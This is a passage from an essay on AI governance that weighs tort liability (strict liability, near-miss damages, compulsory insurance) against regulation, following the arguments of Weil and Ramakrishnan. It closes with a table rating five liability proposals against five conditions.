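Weil believes that tort law, with strict liability, near-miss damages and compulsory insurance, should be the main way of governing advanced AI. He defends this position against van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, who would choose regulation if they had to choose between the two (*Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, 2024). They see tort law as a stopgap until proper rules exist and a useful addition afterwards. Courts can adapt to new cases, and companies find it harder to influence courts in 50 states than a single agency.

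But van der Merwe and colleagues argue that tort law has limits that better rules would not fully remove. Some harms exceed what a company can pay, and judges sometimes limit liability just because it would be "enormous". Lawsuits can take years, and most end in settlements that create no precedent. Many technical experts have close ties to the companies they would have to testify against. Some harms, such as election interference, hardly fit tort law.

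Weil concedes the last point, and adds that liability would work poorly if governments took over AI development or foreign courts refused to enforce American judgments. He thinks early legislation would deal with slow courts, because developers respond to damages they expect as well as damages they have paid. His main argument is still that liability gives developers a reason to look for new precautions, while regulators can require only the precautions they already know about.

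Weil also argues that regulators need to know the size of the risk just as much as juries do, but this seems wrong for a precaution that is clearly worth taking. The example firm's $50 million precaution benefits society if the yearly chance of the $500 billion accident is above 1 in 5,000. A regulator who is sure of that can order the precaution without knowing whether the chance is 1 in 2,000 or 1 in 200. A jury calculating punitive damages would have to choose between those numbers, and the award would differ by a factor of ten. Weil's argument is stronger for precautions that nobody has invented yet, which may be the ones that matter most for AI.

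Ketan Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor and one of his opponents, has since become more doubtful about liability. In September 2024 he wrote in the Wall Street Journal that detailed regulation might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet appeared. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he says that such capabilities are now emerging and that regulation in advance is urgent. He still defends negligence as the basis of liability, partly because strict liability could discourage developers from releasing models that help many people defend themselves against hackers.

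Ramakrishnan worries most that liability discourages companies from investigating their own risks, even though almost nobody else has the knowledge to do it. Near-miss damages could make this worse. If a test raised the example firm's estimate of the yearly risk from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, the higher estimate could add $4.4 billion to the next award. Weil would also count what the firm should have known, but a court would then have to decide what a test that nobody ran would have found.

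Ramakrishnan also warns that a company close to bankruptcy may gamble. After two near misses at $4.9 billion each, the example firm would have only $200 million left. Its owners could then release a dangerous model hoping for a huge profit, since they would have little more to lose if it went wrong. He thinks negligence liability might reduce this temptation, because a reckless gamble could turn the jury against the company in the case it is already fighting.

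He suggests that legislatures could impose extra damages on companies that fail to look for harm, disclose it or hire independent auditors. Directors who had not hired auditors could be personally liable after a catastrophe. These changes would make it more expensive for companies to remain ignorant of harm, but he doubts they would be enough and also wants independent inspectors with legal powers. Weil has not changed his mind, and Harvard College (2026) advertised a talk in February in which he would defend liability as "the central pillar of AI governance".

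Inspectors could also tell careful developers from careless ones, which most of the proposals provide no way to do. No proposal alone satisfies all five conditions under which liability and insurance prevent accidents.

| Proposal | Developer is liable | Charge matches the harm | Someone can pay | Price follows the risk | Decision-makers respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damages for near misses | Repaired by strict liability | Only with enough near misses and very large awards | Only with enough near misses | Unrepaired | Partly, because bills come more often |
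| Capped liability with compulsory insurance | Repaired by strict liability | Unrepaired above the cap | Up to the cap, if insurers sell the cover | Only if the insurer can observe care | Partly, through a yearly premium |
| Fee to a government insurer | No longer needed | Only if the experts are right | Repaired, because the fee comes first | Unrepaired if the fee depends only on computing power | Partly, through a bill for each training run |
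| Joint liability of all developers | Unrepaired | Unrepaired | Partly, up to the industry's wealth | Unrepaired | Partly, through pressure from competitors |
| Payment to the public in advance | No longer needed | Only if someone can set the probability | Repaired, because a developer that cannot pay must stop | Only if the payment falls when the developer takes more care | Partly, through an immediate bill |
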